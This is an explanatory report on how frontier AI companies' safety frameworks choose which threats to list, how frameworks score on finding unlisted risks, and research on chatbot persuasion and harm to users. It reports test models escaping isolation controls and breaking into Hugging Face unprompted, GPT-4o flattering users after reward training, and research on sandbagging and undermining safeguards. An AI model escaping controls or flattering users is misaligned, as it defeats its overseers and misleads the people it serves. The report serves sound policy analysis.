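# Fixed lists of threat categories in frontier AI safety frameworks: what they miss, and the alternatives

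## Safety frameworks and the threats they list

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI company states which severe risks it tests its models for and what it will do once a model is capable enough to pose one. These policies have names such as Responsible Scaling Policy, Preparedness Framework or Frontier Safety Framework. They cover "frontier" models, the most capable of their time, and mostly address harm on the scale of mass deaths or vast economic damage. Nearly every framework relies on a short list of threats, usually chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape human control or speed up their own development.

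Company staff write tests for the threats on such a list and base safeguards on the results, so a danger missing from the list can go untested. This problem predates AI. Regulators of chemical plants and US officials who oversee risky biology research have also worked from lists, and engineers have measured how many hazards a team of analysts overlooks.

METR, a research organisation that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, proposed the idea of a framework in 2023. Anthropic published the first one on 19 September that year, and OpenAI published a beta version later that year. Sixteen companies promised to write one at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more have since made the same promise. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025. The frameworks began as voluntary policies, but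 California law now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with one. Signatories to the European Union's code of practice make similar commitments. The law and the code each have their own definition of the relevant risks.

### The if-then structure

A framework is built around a conditional promise, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls an "if-then" structure. (The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.) A company names a category of threat and describes a capability threshold within it, which is a level of ability at which a model without safeguards could enable extreme harm. It then specifies safeguards for that threshold, such as filters on what the model will answer or stronger protection against theft of the model. The company promises to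 apply these safeguards if tests show that a model has crossed the threshold, and to withhold the model until they are good enough.

OpenAI's framework, for example, sets two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. In the wording that METR reproduces, a model reaches "High" when it gives novices with only a basic technical background meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what they could do using the tools of 2021. A model reaches "Critical" when it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or when it can run the whole engineering process through connected equipment without a person. OpenAI must have safeguards working before it releases a model that reaches High, and during development for one that reaches Critical, whether or not it plans to release it.

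Nobody can test directly whether a model would help a stranger build a weapon, so companies measure proxies. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document that the company wrote to meet legal requirements, testing starts with evaluations of such proxies. A low score can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold. After a high score, which does not prove that the model has reached it, OpenAI turns to human experts and to slower, more expensive studies. When OpenAI could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, it has sometimes treated the model as if it had.

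This structure was seriously tested in 2026, when OpenAI paused work on a model called Astra after finding that it might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the finding in *Path to Astra*, saying that with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at the Critical level, which required stronger safeguards.

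Anthropic has loosened the link between "if" and "then". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of the company's policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. A rewrite in February 2026 separated what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change by arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it says the company cannot commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally. Crossing a threshold still has consequences. For example, a model that crosses the one for automated AI research triggers outside review of Anthropic's risk report if the company has cut important material from the public version.

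### What six companies list

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect in July 2026 and was still current when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page, on 2 December. OpenAI has two lists, an older one in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and a newer one in the legal framework. In May 2026 the company described the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation of its approach. In August 2026 it said it was rewriting the document, because most of it dates from December 2023 and no longer fits the systems the company builds. For Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, the table gives the versions that METR surveyed in December 2025. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and "misalignment" refers to AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend.

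| Company | Framework and date | Threats listed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4, July 2026 | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings; automated research and development |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2, April 2025 (rewrite announced August 2026) | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
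| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Cyber offence; CBRN; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0, as of December 2025 | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine learning research and development; misalignment |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, as of December 2025 | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, as of December 2025 | CBRN weapons; offensive cyber operations; advanced autonomy, including AI research and development |
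| xAI | Risk Management Framework, as of December 2025 | Malicious use, including CBRN and cyber weapons; loss of control |

Chemical and biological weapons appear in every row, but the lists otherwise differ. METR recorded cyber operations among the threats in version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, but version 3.4 has no threshold for cyber operations or for nuclear or radiological weapons. Meta's list doesn't include AI systems acting on their own. OpenAI lists harmful manipulation in only one of its two documents, though both cover its models. Some headings are also broader than others, so xAI's two may cover as much as Google DeepMind's five.

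Some companies outside the table list other kinds of harm. NVIDIA includes unlawful discrimination at scale, and the Canadian developer Cohere includes child sexual exploitation and insecure code. These harms are grave, but few people would call them catastrophic in the sense the larger developers intend. Which threats a company lists depends on what it has decided its framework is for.

### How a threat gets onto the list

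Companies find candidate threats through threat modelling, a practice they took from cybersecurity and national security. Analysts may start from a disaster, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and ask how an AI model could help cause it, or they may start from something a model can do and ask how someone might misuse it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, good threat modelling does both, using forecasts, expert surveys, workshops, tabletop exercises and the history of comparable technologies. The result is a set of scenarios that specify who does what, and which of the model's abilities they use. In one of Meta's scenarios, small groups with low or moderate skill carry out complex laboratory procedures reliably enough to make a known weapon.

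Developers then derive tests and thresholds from the scenarios. Google DeepMind describes this step most plainly. In a passage that METR quotes, the company says it analyses "the main foreseeable paths" from a model to severe harm and sets its thresholds at the minimum capabilities a model would need to follow one of them. The method is sensible, but it covers only the paths that the company can foresee.

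Not every threat that analysts can imagine earns a place. The Forum gives four features that make a risk suitable for a framework:

- **Heightened marginal risk.** The model adds danger beyond what existing tools, such as search engines, already make possible.
- **Severity and scale.** The harm could reach many people or cost tens of billions of dollars.
- **Credibility.** There is a believable pathway to the harm, even if the harm is unlikely.
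- **Velocity and irreversibility.** The damage could be instantaneous, or impossible to undo, and might come with little warning.

OpenAI requires a risk to meet all five of its criteria. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Four of these correspond closely to the Forum's features. "Measurable" has no counterpart there, and it concerns the state of testing science rather than the danger itself. A plausible, new and severe threat can therefore fail because nobody has built a good test for it. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* places such cases in "Research Categories", which include models that deliberately underperform on tests, models that copy themselves and adapt, and models that undermine safeguards. The company studies them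 and tries to build threat models and tests, but it does not yet track them as it tracks biology or cybersecurity.

Requiring harm to be sudden or irreversible also excludes damage that builds up slowly and that someone could in principle repair. The marginal-risk requirement can lead to what the Forum calls "risk creep". If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the tools already available, including earlier models, no single release adds enough risk to count, but the total danger keeps growing. A fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021, avoids this, but the Forum says a company that keeps an old baseline may be at a disadvantage against less careful rivals.

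The frameworks also differ on what counts as "severe". OpenAI's legal framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, while Anthropic writes of existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". A harm can therefore be well above OpenAI's threshold and far below Anthropic's.

### The case for keeping the list short

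The best argument for a short list is that a company needs thresholds, defined in advance and in terms staff can check, to know when to stop and add protection. The Forum argues that the concrete triggers in an if-then structure keep companies from spending on safeguards long before a danger is real or putting them off when it is close. A general instruction to watch for anything that might go badly wrong provides no such trigger, whereas biologists can design experiments to test whether a novice can make a known pathogen with a model's help.

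Triggers are hard to write even for threats that experts have studied for years, and each added category requires more of this work. For example, Anthropic considers its threshold for automated AI research met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress runs at double its normal rate for reasons that plausibly include automation. By Anthropic's arithmetic, if a year of normal progress brings a ninefold gain in effective scale (three times the computing power, used three times as efficiently), a year at double speed brings two such gains, or about an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Even with this level of detail, Anthropic has revised the definition twice since February 2026 and concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

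On 10 November 2026 the company announced that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes its explanation that it based the judgement on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current ones. Even when a listed category has a carefully worded threshold, then, the decision that it has been met can rest on a forecast. That weakens the claim that listed threats are testable, but it does little to support a longer list, because most additions would be harder to define precisely. OpenAI's legal framework, for example, names harmful manipulation but sets out no tiers for it, and the company thinks that monitoring after release will often work better than testing beforehand.

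Limited attention and money are another reason to keep the list short. Companies say they want to reserve extreme measures, such as holding back a model or halting its training, for extreme outcomes. The Forum compares this with nuclear energy and finance, where organisations separate manageable risks from those that call for exceptional precautions. Testing capacity is also limited. Anthropic originally required a full round of tests every three months, but moved to six after finding that the schedule pushed its teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly. Safeguards cost even more than tests. By Constantin's account, the monitoring that OpenAI made mandatory in August 2026 for its most capable training runs adds about 20% to the computing bill. A company that spread such measures over thirty threats would probably carry out all of them less well.

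A company that leaves a harm off its list may still address it in other ways. Anthropic points to its usage policy and its research on effects on society, and says it wants its scaling policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in the 2025 revision and relies on its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse to address it. These other policies generally lack an if-then promise. A usage policy, for example, restricts what customers may do but does not commit the company to withhold a model that has become too good at something.

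The Forum also argues that a short list of agreed dangers makes common standards easier to reach. Governments in very different countries agree that a pandemic weapon would be a catastrophe, and international law already deals with some of these threats, whereas views on other AI harms vary with culture. No company treats its list as final. In October 2024, Anthropic added automated AI research to its list and downgraded models' ability to replicate themselves from a threshold to a checkpoint that prompts further testing. Some developers also study how people use released models, or consult experts in fields their lists don't cover, to catch risks they have missed.

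These are good reasons for having a short list of commitments, though much of the case comes from the companies the lists govern. It is less clear that the reasons justify looking only for the threats on the list, since a company could search widely and still reserve its heaviest measures for a few threats.

### Three ways to miss a harm

Safety engineers separate the search for hazards from the commitments that follow it. They define a hazard as a source of potential harm, or a state of a system that can lead to harm. During hazard identification, analysts work out what could go wrong, before they judge how likely or how bad it would be. If they miss a hazard at this step, even careful calculations later will leave it out.

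How much an omission matters depends on the kind of list. A closed list is exhaustive, so anything it does not name is out of scope. An illustrative list gives examples of a wider principle, which can also cover things the list does not name. Real frameworks fall between the two. Anthropic promises that its risk reports will cover "at a minimum" the threats in its policy, which leaves room for others. OpenAI's legal framework opens with a general test, which defines scope by a property (here, foreseeable and material risk of severe harm), and then names the four categories it "currently" addresses. In daily work such a list may function as a closed one, because the tests and tiers are for those four categories.

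A list can miss a harm in three ways. An *excluded harm* is one its writers knew about and left out, with or without giving a reason. OpenAI, for example, put nuclear and radiological weapons among its Research Categories and not on its main list. Its legal framework does name them, and it explains why the company has built its safeguards mainly around biology and chemistry, so critics can dispute the reasoning: the expertise for nuclear and radiological weapons is classified, fissile material is hard to get, and nobody can study the problem fully outside a classified setting.

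An *unforeseen harm* is one the authors had not thought of. People worried that refrigerants could poison them or catch fire, so around 1930 chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons, which were neither poisonous nor flammable. In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed that these gases could destroy the ozone layer. Debating the selection criteria in 1930 would not have helped, because nobody had yet thought of ozone depletion as a harm to consider.

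In the third kind, an *unlisted route*, the harm is on the list but the threat scenarios leave out the way it comes about, so the gap is easy to overlook. In 2026 OpenAI ran internal cybersecurity tests on models with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although they had no instruction to target it. Both of OpenAI's lists include cyberattacks. But its legal framework describes the danger chiefly as a model that lowers the barriers for malicious actors or increases the damage an attack can do, and no malicious actor was involved in this test. The heading "loss of control" fits better, though OpenAI calls most of its tiers there exploratory. The company's monitoring was not running on the model that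 escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do.

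## Twelve company frameworks scored on finding unlisted risks

A company can find unforeseen harms and unlisted routes only by looking outside its existing threat scenarios. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025, revised 2026), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one under the Seoul commitments. Nine companies scored 0% on committing to look for unknown risks before they release a model, and none scored above 10%.

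### How the researchers scored the frameworks

All six authors worked at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They based their 65 weighted criteria on a proposal by Campos and colleagues, which adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to AI. The criteria form four groups that count equally: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the whole process. Scoring twelve companies on every criterion produced 780 scores.

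A framework scores 0% if it does not mention the matter, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% only for an exemplary one. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored governance, then two others reviewed all the scores for sound reasoning and consistency between companies. The team published more than 100,000 words of explanation, with the passages behind each score, so readers can check its judgements. It also kept revising until few disagreements remained, but this does not measure how often people scoring separately would agree.

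Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would get 54%, which the researchers call the "peer ceiling". They deliberately chose an aspirational standard, so the low totals partly reflect the youth of the field.

### Results on risk identification

The median score for risk identification was 16%, with a range of 7% to 32% and a peer ceiling of 47%. Known risks, including the reasons for leaving some out, count for 40% of the score, the search for unknown risks for 20%, and the modelling of paths from an AI system to a harm for 40%. OpenAI scored highest, at 32%, with 63% on known risks, 0% on unknown risks and 18% on modelling (0.4 × 63 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 18 ≈ 32).

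The table gives the scores most relevant to unlisted risks. The last column covers efforts to find new dangers in models already in use. It comes from a different group of criteria, on reducing risks.

| Company | Risk identification overall | Explaining exclusions | Finding unknown risks before release | Finding new risks after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 32% | 50% | 0% | 10% |
| Anthropic | 26% | 25% | 0% | 5% |
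| Meta | 23% | 10% | 0% | 63% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| xAI | 22% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| G42 | 17% | 25% | 7% | 25% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 10% | 7% | 5% |
| Magic | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Amazon | 11% | 0% | 10% | 5% |
| Cohere | 7% | 10% | 0% | 25% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Naver | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Nine of the twelve companies monitor two to four domains, and most don't explain why they left others out. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, scored above 10% for explaining exclusions. OpenAI scored 50% for publishing its criteria for including a risk, although it did not say why the excluded categories fail them. Cohere excludes nuclear and radiological risks and self-replicating AI because it considers the studies "limited in their methodological maturity". It still scored only 10%, and the researchers note that it doesn't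 say how it reached this view or what would change it.

The researchers judged coverage of known risks against a short list: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, manipulation, and loss of control (including automated AI research). Google DeepMind, which they describe as the only company to cover all four domains, got 75% for coverage. A company could therefore do well on this part with a closed list of the same four threats. The search for unknown risks is meant to catch everything else, but full marks for it would add only five points to a company's overall score, because it makes up 20% of a group worth 25%.

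### What full marks would have required

To get full marks on unknown risks, a company had to commit to a process for finding them before it releases a frontier model. The process could look for a new domain of risk or for a change in the danger within a listed one. The researchers' example is a model that accepts much longer inputs and so gets better at unfamiliar tasks. The company also had to describe the time, resources and access its testers get and the expertise they need to recognise a hazard, and justify both. An internal team counts for 70% of the marks, and an outside team working under the same conditions counts for 30%.

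The researchers call this open-ended red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses without a predetermined list of harm categories.

Three companies scored above zero, and each earned its 10% without describing a process for discovering new categories of risk. Amazon wrote that its internal and external red teamers are "critical in surfacing early insights into emerging critical capabilities", which earned 10% on both parts of the score. G42 suggested that red teaming might turn up new risks, and NVIDIA said it might test for "emerging risks". These two each earned 10% for internal work only, or 7% after weighting.

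Meta scored 0% before release and 63% after it, by far the highest post-release score. The company describes workshops where experts look for new catastrophic outcomes and threat scenarios, promises to design tests for any they identify, and allows for new domains in its framework. But it doesn't say how often it holds the workshops. The researchers also object that Meta's process starts only when a model could carry out a threat scenario from beginning to end, so it may miss harmful abilities that fall short of that.

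### What a low score can show

Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, not model reports, research papers or internal procedures, so some relevant work earned no credit. For example, Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in a 2022 research paper, but Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether this was a lasting practice or an experiment the company had since dropped.

The Future of Life Institute, which publishes an index of AI companies' safety practices, read many of the same frameworks more generously. Its indicator on unknown risks describes what companies do without scoring it. According to the institute, Anthropic and OpenAI both use red teaming and bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who report flaws), which can reveal unknown threats. It credits Meta with its workshops and Google DeepMind with promising to keep assessing "whether there are other risk domains where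 severe risks may arise". Stelling and colleagues gave Meta and Google DeepMind 0% for the search before release. The two readings are compatible, because Stelling and colleagues counted Meta's workshops as monitoring after release, and Google DeepMind's promise doesn't specify a team, method or timetable.

A score of 0% therefore shows that a company has made no specific public promise to look for unlisted risks, though its staff may still look for them. A high score could also mislead, because the researchers checked only whether a framework describes a process, not how good it is. Companies also break promises. xAI committed in its framework to sharing test results, then released Grok 4 without the report that usually contains them.

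Even so, a written commitment is better than an unwritten practice, which a company can drop without telling anyone. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation.

The study cannot show whether weak frameworks lead companies to miss actual harms, because it has no record of dangers that each company discovered late to compare with the scores. One incident suggests that any link is weak. OpenAI scored highest for risk identification, but its models later broke into Hugging Face by a route that its threat scenarios did not describe.

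SaferAI also has a stake in the results. Three of the study's six authors helped write the proposal behind the criteria and, as the study discloses, SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third overall. These ties matter more for the ranking than for the finding on unknown risks, because G42 got only 7% there and anyone can check whether a framework describes a search for them.

### Changes to the frameworks

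The beta version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, listed "Seeking out unknown-unknowns" as the second of its five key elements. OpenAI promised a dedicated workstream to identify and add new categories of risk, and conceded that its list was "almost certainly not exhaustive". It removed this element in the April 2025 revision, and Stelling and colleagues say the company would have scored higher if it had kept it.

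Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, criticised the removal in his article *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, arguing that OpenAI had replaced a standing category for unknown dangers with a plan to revise the framework once they become known. The Research Categories introduced in the same revision only partly fill the gap, because they cover emerging abilities that the company has already named.

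Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published changes to their frameworks since the scoring, but none of the changes described below is a clear commitment to search for unlisted risks before release. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which it replaced in February 2026. In its log of versions 3.0 to 3.3, Anthropic lists regular risk reports, a roadmap of safety goals, and clearer thresholds for automated research and for novel weapons. It also lists a change that lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, request outside reviews. These changes mostly improve how the company assesses and reports the threats it already tracks.

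In its legal framework of May 2026, OpenAI says it draws its ideas about risk from its own research and, where appropriate, from academics, specialists, industry bodies and governments. It also has a response plan for many types of safety incident, which it may learn of through automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. These channels could reveal an unlisted harm, but usually only after something had gone wrong.

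Google DeepMind (2025) mentioned "systematic risk identification" when it announced version 3.0 of its framework. On 17 April 2026 it added a notice about version 3.1, which introduces lower capability levels in certain domains so that staff can spot less extreme risks sooner. The company says version 3.1 also gives more detail on risk management, starting with identification. That detail could include a wider search for risks, but the notice does not mention one.

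### Open problems in risk identification

A company that promised such a search would still have to work out how to do it well. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, list five unsolved problems in risk identification:

- Companies concentrate on what a model can do or tends to do. They pay less attention to the tools and access it has, the setting in which it runs, and the way people use it.
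- Existing techniques cope poorly with unknown risks, complex interactions, and small changes that have large effects.
- Past incidents are a poor guide to events without precedent. Many incident databases also rely on voluntary reports, so they may over-represent cases that attracted public attention.
- Many safeguards are so new that nobody has good evidence of how reliably they work in practice.
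- Many harms appear only after other companies have built a model into their products, long after its developer first assessed it.

Ziosi and colleagues treat only the first of these as a failure to apply accepted practice. They attribute the problem with safeguards to a lack of scientific consensus, and the other three to a poor fit between frontier AI and traditional risk management. This helps explain the low scores, since no company had a good example to copy (the best score for finding unknown risks was 10%). But it only partly excuses the companies. OpenAI's beta framework shows that a company can commit to a search before the methods are mature, and Stelling and colleagues point to published methods for open-ended red teaming.

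The two papers are not fully independent, because Henry Papadatos and Malcolm Murray of SaferAI worked on both. But Ziosi and colleagues also repeat a warning that catalogues of AI risks, though they help analysts avoid blind spots, can give a misleading sense of completeness where data are lacking. This counts against SaferAI's coverage criterion, which rewards companies for including the main risks listed in such catalogues.

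### Allowing for dangers nobody can detect

Even a good search will miss some dangers, and Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that companies must allow for these too. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI, published the essay, but the essay gives only the authors' own views. It compares AI development to walking into a minefield, where people need to avoid the mines they can detect, get better at detecting mines, and avoid those they can't yet detect.

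The reviewers examined five frameworks dated between December 2023 and March 2025. They found that most tried to manage known threats and some supported research that could reveal more, but almost none dealt with dangers that nobody can yet detect. The five included OpenAI's beta framework, which promised to seek out unknown risks, so the reviewers did not consider such a promise enough.

They want each company to estimate the total risk it creates, including the chance that it has failed to anticipate a dangerous ability or that its tests have missed one. It should stop if the risk outweighs the expected benefits. They point to older industries as models. Oil companies investigate accidents and near misses partly to turn unknown risks into documented ones, which managers must then accept or plan for. NASA often publishes estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure and the thresholds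 at which it would halt.

The scores support Collman and colleagues' complaint that companies avoid numbers, because all twelve got 0% for stating the risk they would accept as a product of severity and probability. Their remedy, publishing a number, is harder to defend. Engineers can estimate how often a valve fails from long experience, but nobody has a comparable record for dangers that nobody has thought of. Collman and colleagues accept that the number may be a guess, but reply that outsiders can at least criticise a published guess. That is a fair point, although a company under commercial pressure could choose a comforting figure. Collman and colleagues expect an honest estimate to show that further scaling is reckless. A reader who doubts this can still accept that a framework should leave a margin for risks the company has missed.

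Anthropic has since moved some way towards using numbers. It says its new risk reports quantify risk across all its deployed models. But in the first report it focuses on "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks", which is much narrower than the total risk that Collman and colleagues ask for.

One of their examples is a danger the company had already recognised. In its March 2025 policy, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models could pose risks, but left persuasion out of its commitments because it was "not yet sufficiently understood". In the same policy, it promised to make a compelling case that no threat it had left unevaluated posed a substantial risk. Collman and colleagues argue that poor understanding of a danger is not evidence that the danger is small.

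## Persuasion and harm to chatbot users

Anthropic left persuasion out of its commitments from the start. OpenAI tracked it for sixteen months, then dropped it and published its reasons, so its exclusion is unusually well documented. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has never had a category for harm to individual chatbot users, including suicide and psychosis, although the company has estimated how many users show signs of being at risk.

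### OpenAI drops persuasion and Google DeepMind adds it

OpenAI's beta framework of December 2023 covered persuasion alongside cybersecurity, CBRN weapons and model autonomy, and rated models from "low" to "critical" in each category. A model rated "critical" for persuasion could write content that would convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI promised not to release a model that still rated "high" or above with its safeguards in place. Its recent models had reached "medium" by the time it dropped the category, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), so a rise of one level could have blocked a release.

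OpenAI explains the decision in one paragraph of its revised framework of 15 April 2025. It notes that its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, already prohibits using its products to manipulate political views. It argues that many problems with AI persuasion need society-wide solutions, such as technical standards that show where content came from. It also says persuasion does not fit the framework's criteria, which cover only "severe harm", meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The company promised to keep studying its models' persuasive and "relational" abilities, including their effect on emotional well-being, and to keep investigating influence operations.

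Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as an issue for society and regulators instead of a core risk. Mowshowitz objected more strongly in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He had considered the inclusion of persuasion one of the best features of the first version, because similar frameworks at other companies lacked it. He also noted that OpenAI had not even made persuasion a Research Category, though it had done so for nuclear weapons.

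Five months later, in September 2025, Google DeepMind made the opposite choice and added harmful manipulation to version 3.0 of its framework. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, leading to severe harm. The changes it announced with version 3.1 in April 2026 did not include removing the category.

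OpenAI has since brought persuasion back in one of its two documents. Its legal framework of May 2026 lists harmful manipulation, which European rules also name, and describes it as including influence operations and election interference. But OpenAI calls its approach to this category "exploratory". It estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three categories in that document but not yet for this one.

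OpenAI's published documents show no change to the *Preparedness Framework* itself in this respect. In September 2026, OpenAI still used it to judge Astra and linked to the April 2025 update. The company had promised a rewritten framework in August, but it does not appear among the posts from 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's *Safety* news page, which include a new Model Spec and protections for teenagers.

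### How persuasive chatbots are

Research published since OpenAI dropped the category shows that AI models can be more persuasive than skilled professionals. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. The researchers, several of them from the UK government's AI Security Institute, asked people to rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. Either an AI model or a human argued for the proposal, and participants weren't told which. These conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics.

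The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours each of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and the AI models raised it by 4.6 points more than they did. Nineteen professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers, raised agreement by 6.9 points, 5.9 points less than the AI models. In the last experiment, canvassers and an AI model asked people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the model raised it by 21 pence.

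The models' advantage seems to come from how much they write. A typical AI reply had 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far opinions moved, but accurate claims were no more persuasive than inaccurate ones, and people could barely tell them apart.

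When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect or any effect on donations.

These experiments measure what happens once someone has agreed to a long political conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could change people's minds during ordinary use. They built an assistant with web search, voice and other common features, and paid registered voters in three US states to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for the next eight:

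- The covert group's chatbot argued against the user's own view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally.
- The control group used the ordinary chatbot throughout.
- The open-persuasion group also used the ordinary chatbot, but at the end had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The researchers then treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in an imaginary referendum. Eight weeks of covert argument moved the vote by 1 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect on votes could be zero. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. A more sensitive three-question scale detected a small effect from the covert argument, about a tenth the size of the open conversation's effect.

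One reason for the difference is that the covert chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the covert group never encountered the argument, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to encourage talk about the economy. This doesn't explain the whole difference, because Velez and colleagues estimated that the effect on people who did receive the argument was still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert mentions were also brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one.

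Timing probably exaggerates the difference between open and covert persuasion. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, but people in the covert group might have last seen the argument weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations gave the chatbot an opening to make the argument in the final day, the covert effect was about three times as large as in the whole group, though still less than a third of the open effect. Opinions drifted back quickly in the British experiments, so a fairer test would have surveyed the open-persuasion group again after a few weeks.

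The field experiment gives some support to OpenAI's decision. A company that secretly changed its chatbot's instructions would probably change few votes, and users might notice, since the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. Even the open conversations fell well short of the old critical threshold. In the British experiments, 48% of people who initially opposed a proposal supported it after talking to an AI model. That is a high rate, but it falls short of the threshold's "almost anyone", and participants gave up nothing by changing their minds about a policy in a survey.

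This is only partly reassuring, because Velez and colleagues studied one issue and changed only the chatbot's instructions. They did not train a model to persuade, which can make it more persuasive. They also note that even a small shift could matter in a close election. Their results provide little evidence about campaigns that use AI to message voters directly, where the political conversation has already begun.

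### Flattery, suicide and psychosis

Chatbots can influence more than political opinion. On 25 April 2025, ten days after publishing its revised framework, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users excessively, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

In an account published that May, OpenAI traced the problem to several training changes that had each looked useful. One of them rewarded the model for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people tend to like agreeable answers. The company's standard tests and a trial with a small number of users gave good results. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the model anyway. It also admitted paying too little attention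 to how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. The harm was therefore partly unforeseen, even though the framework published that month mentioned research on emotional well-being.

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI denied responsibility and said the chatbot had repeatedly urged him to seek help. Seven more lawsuits in November alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to suicides or severe delusions. By August 2026 the company faced "a string of lawsuits" over harm to young people or their deaths, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026). These are allegations, and it is hard to establish why any one person took their own life.

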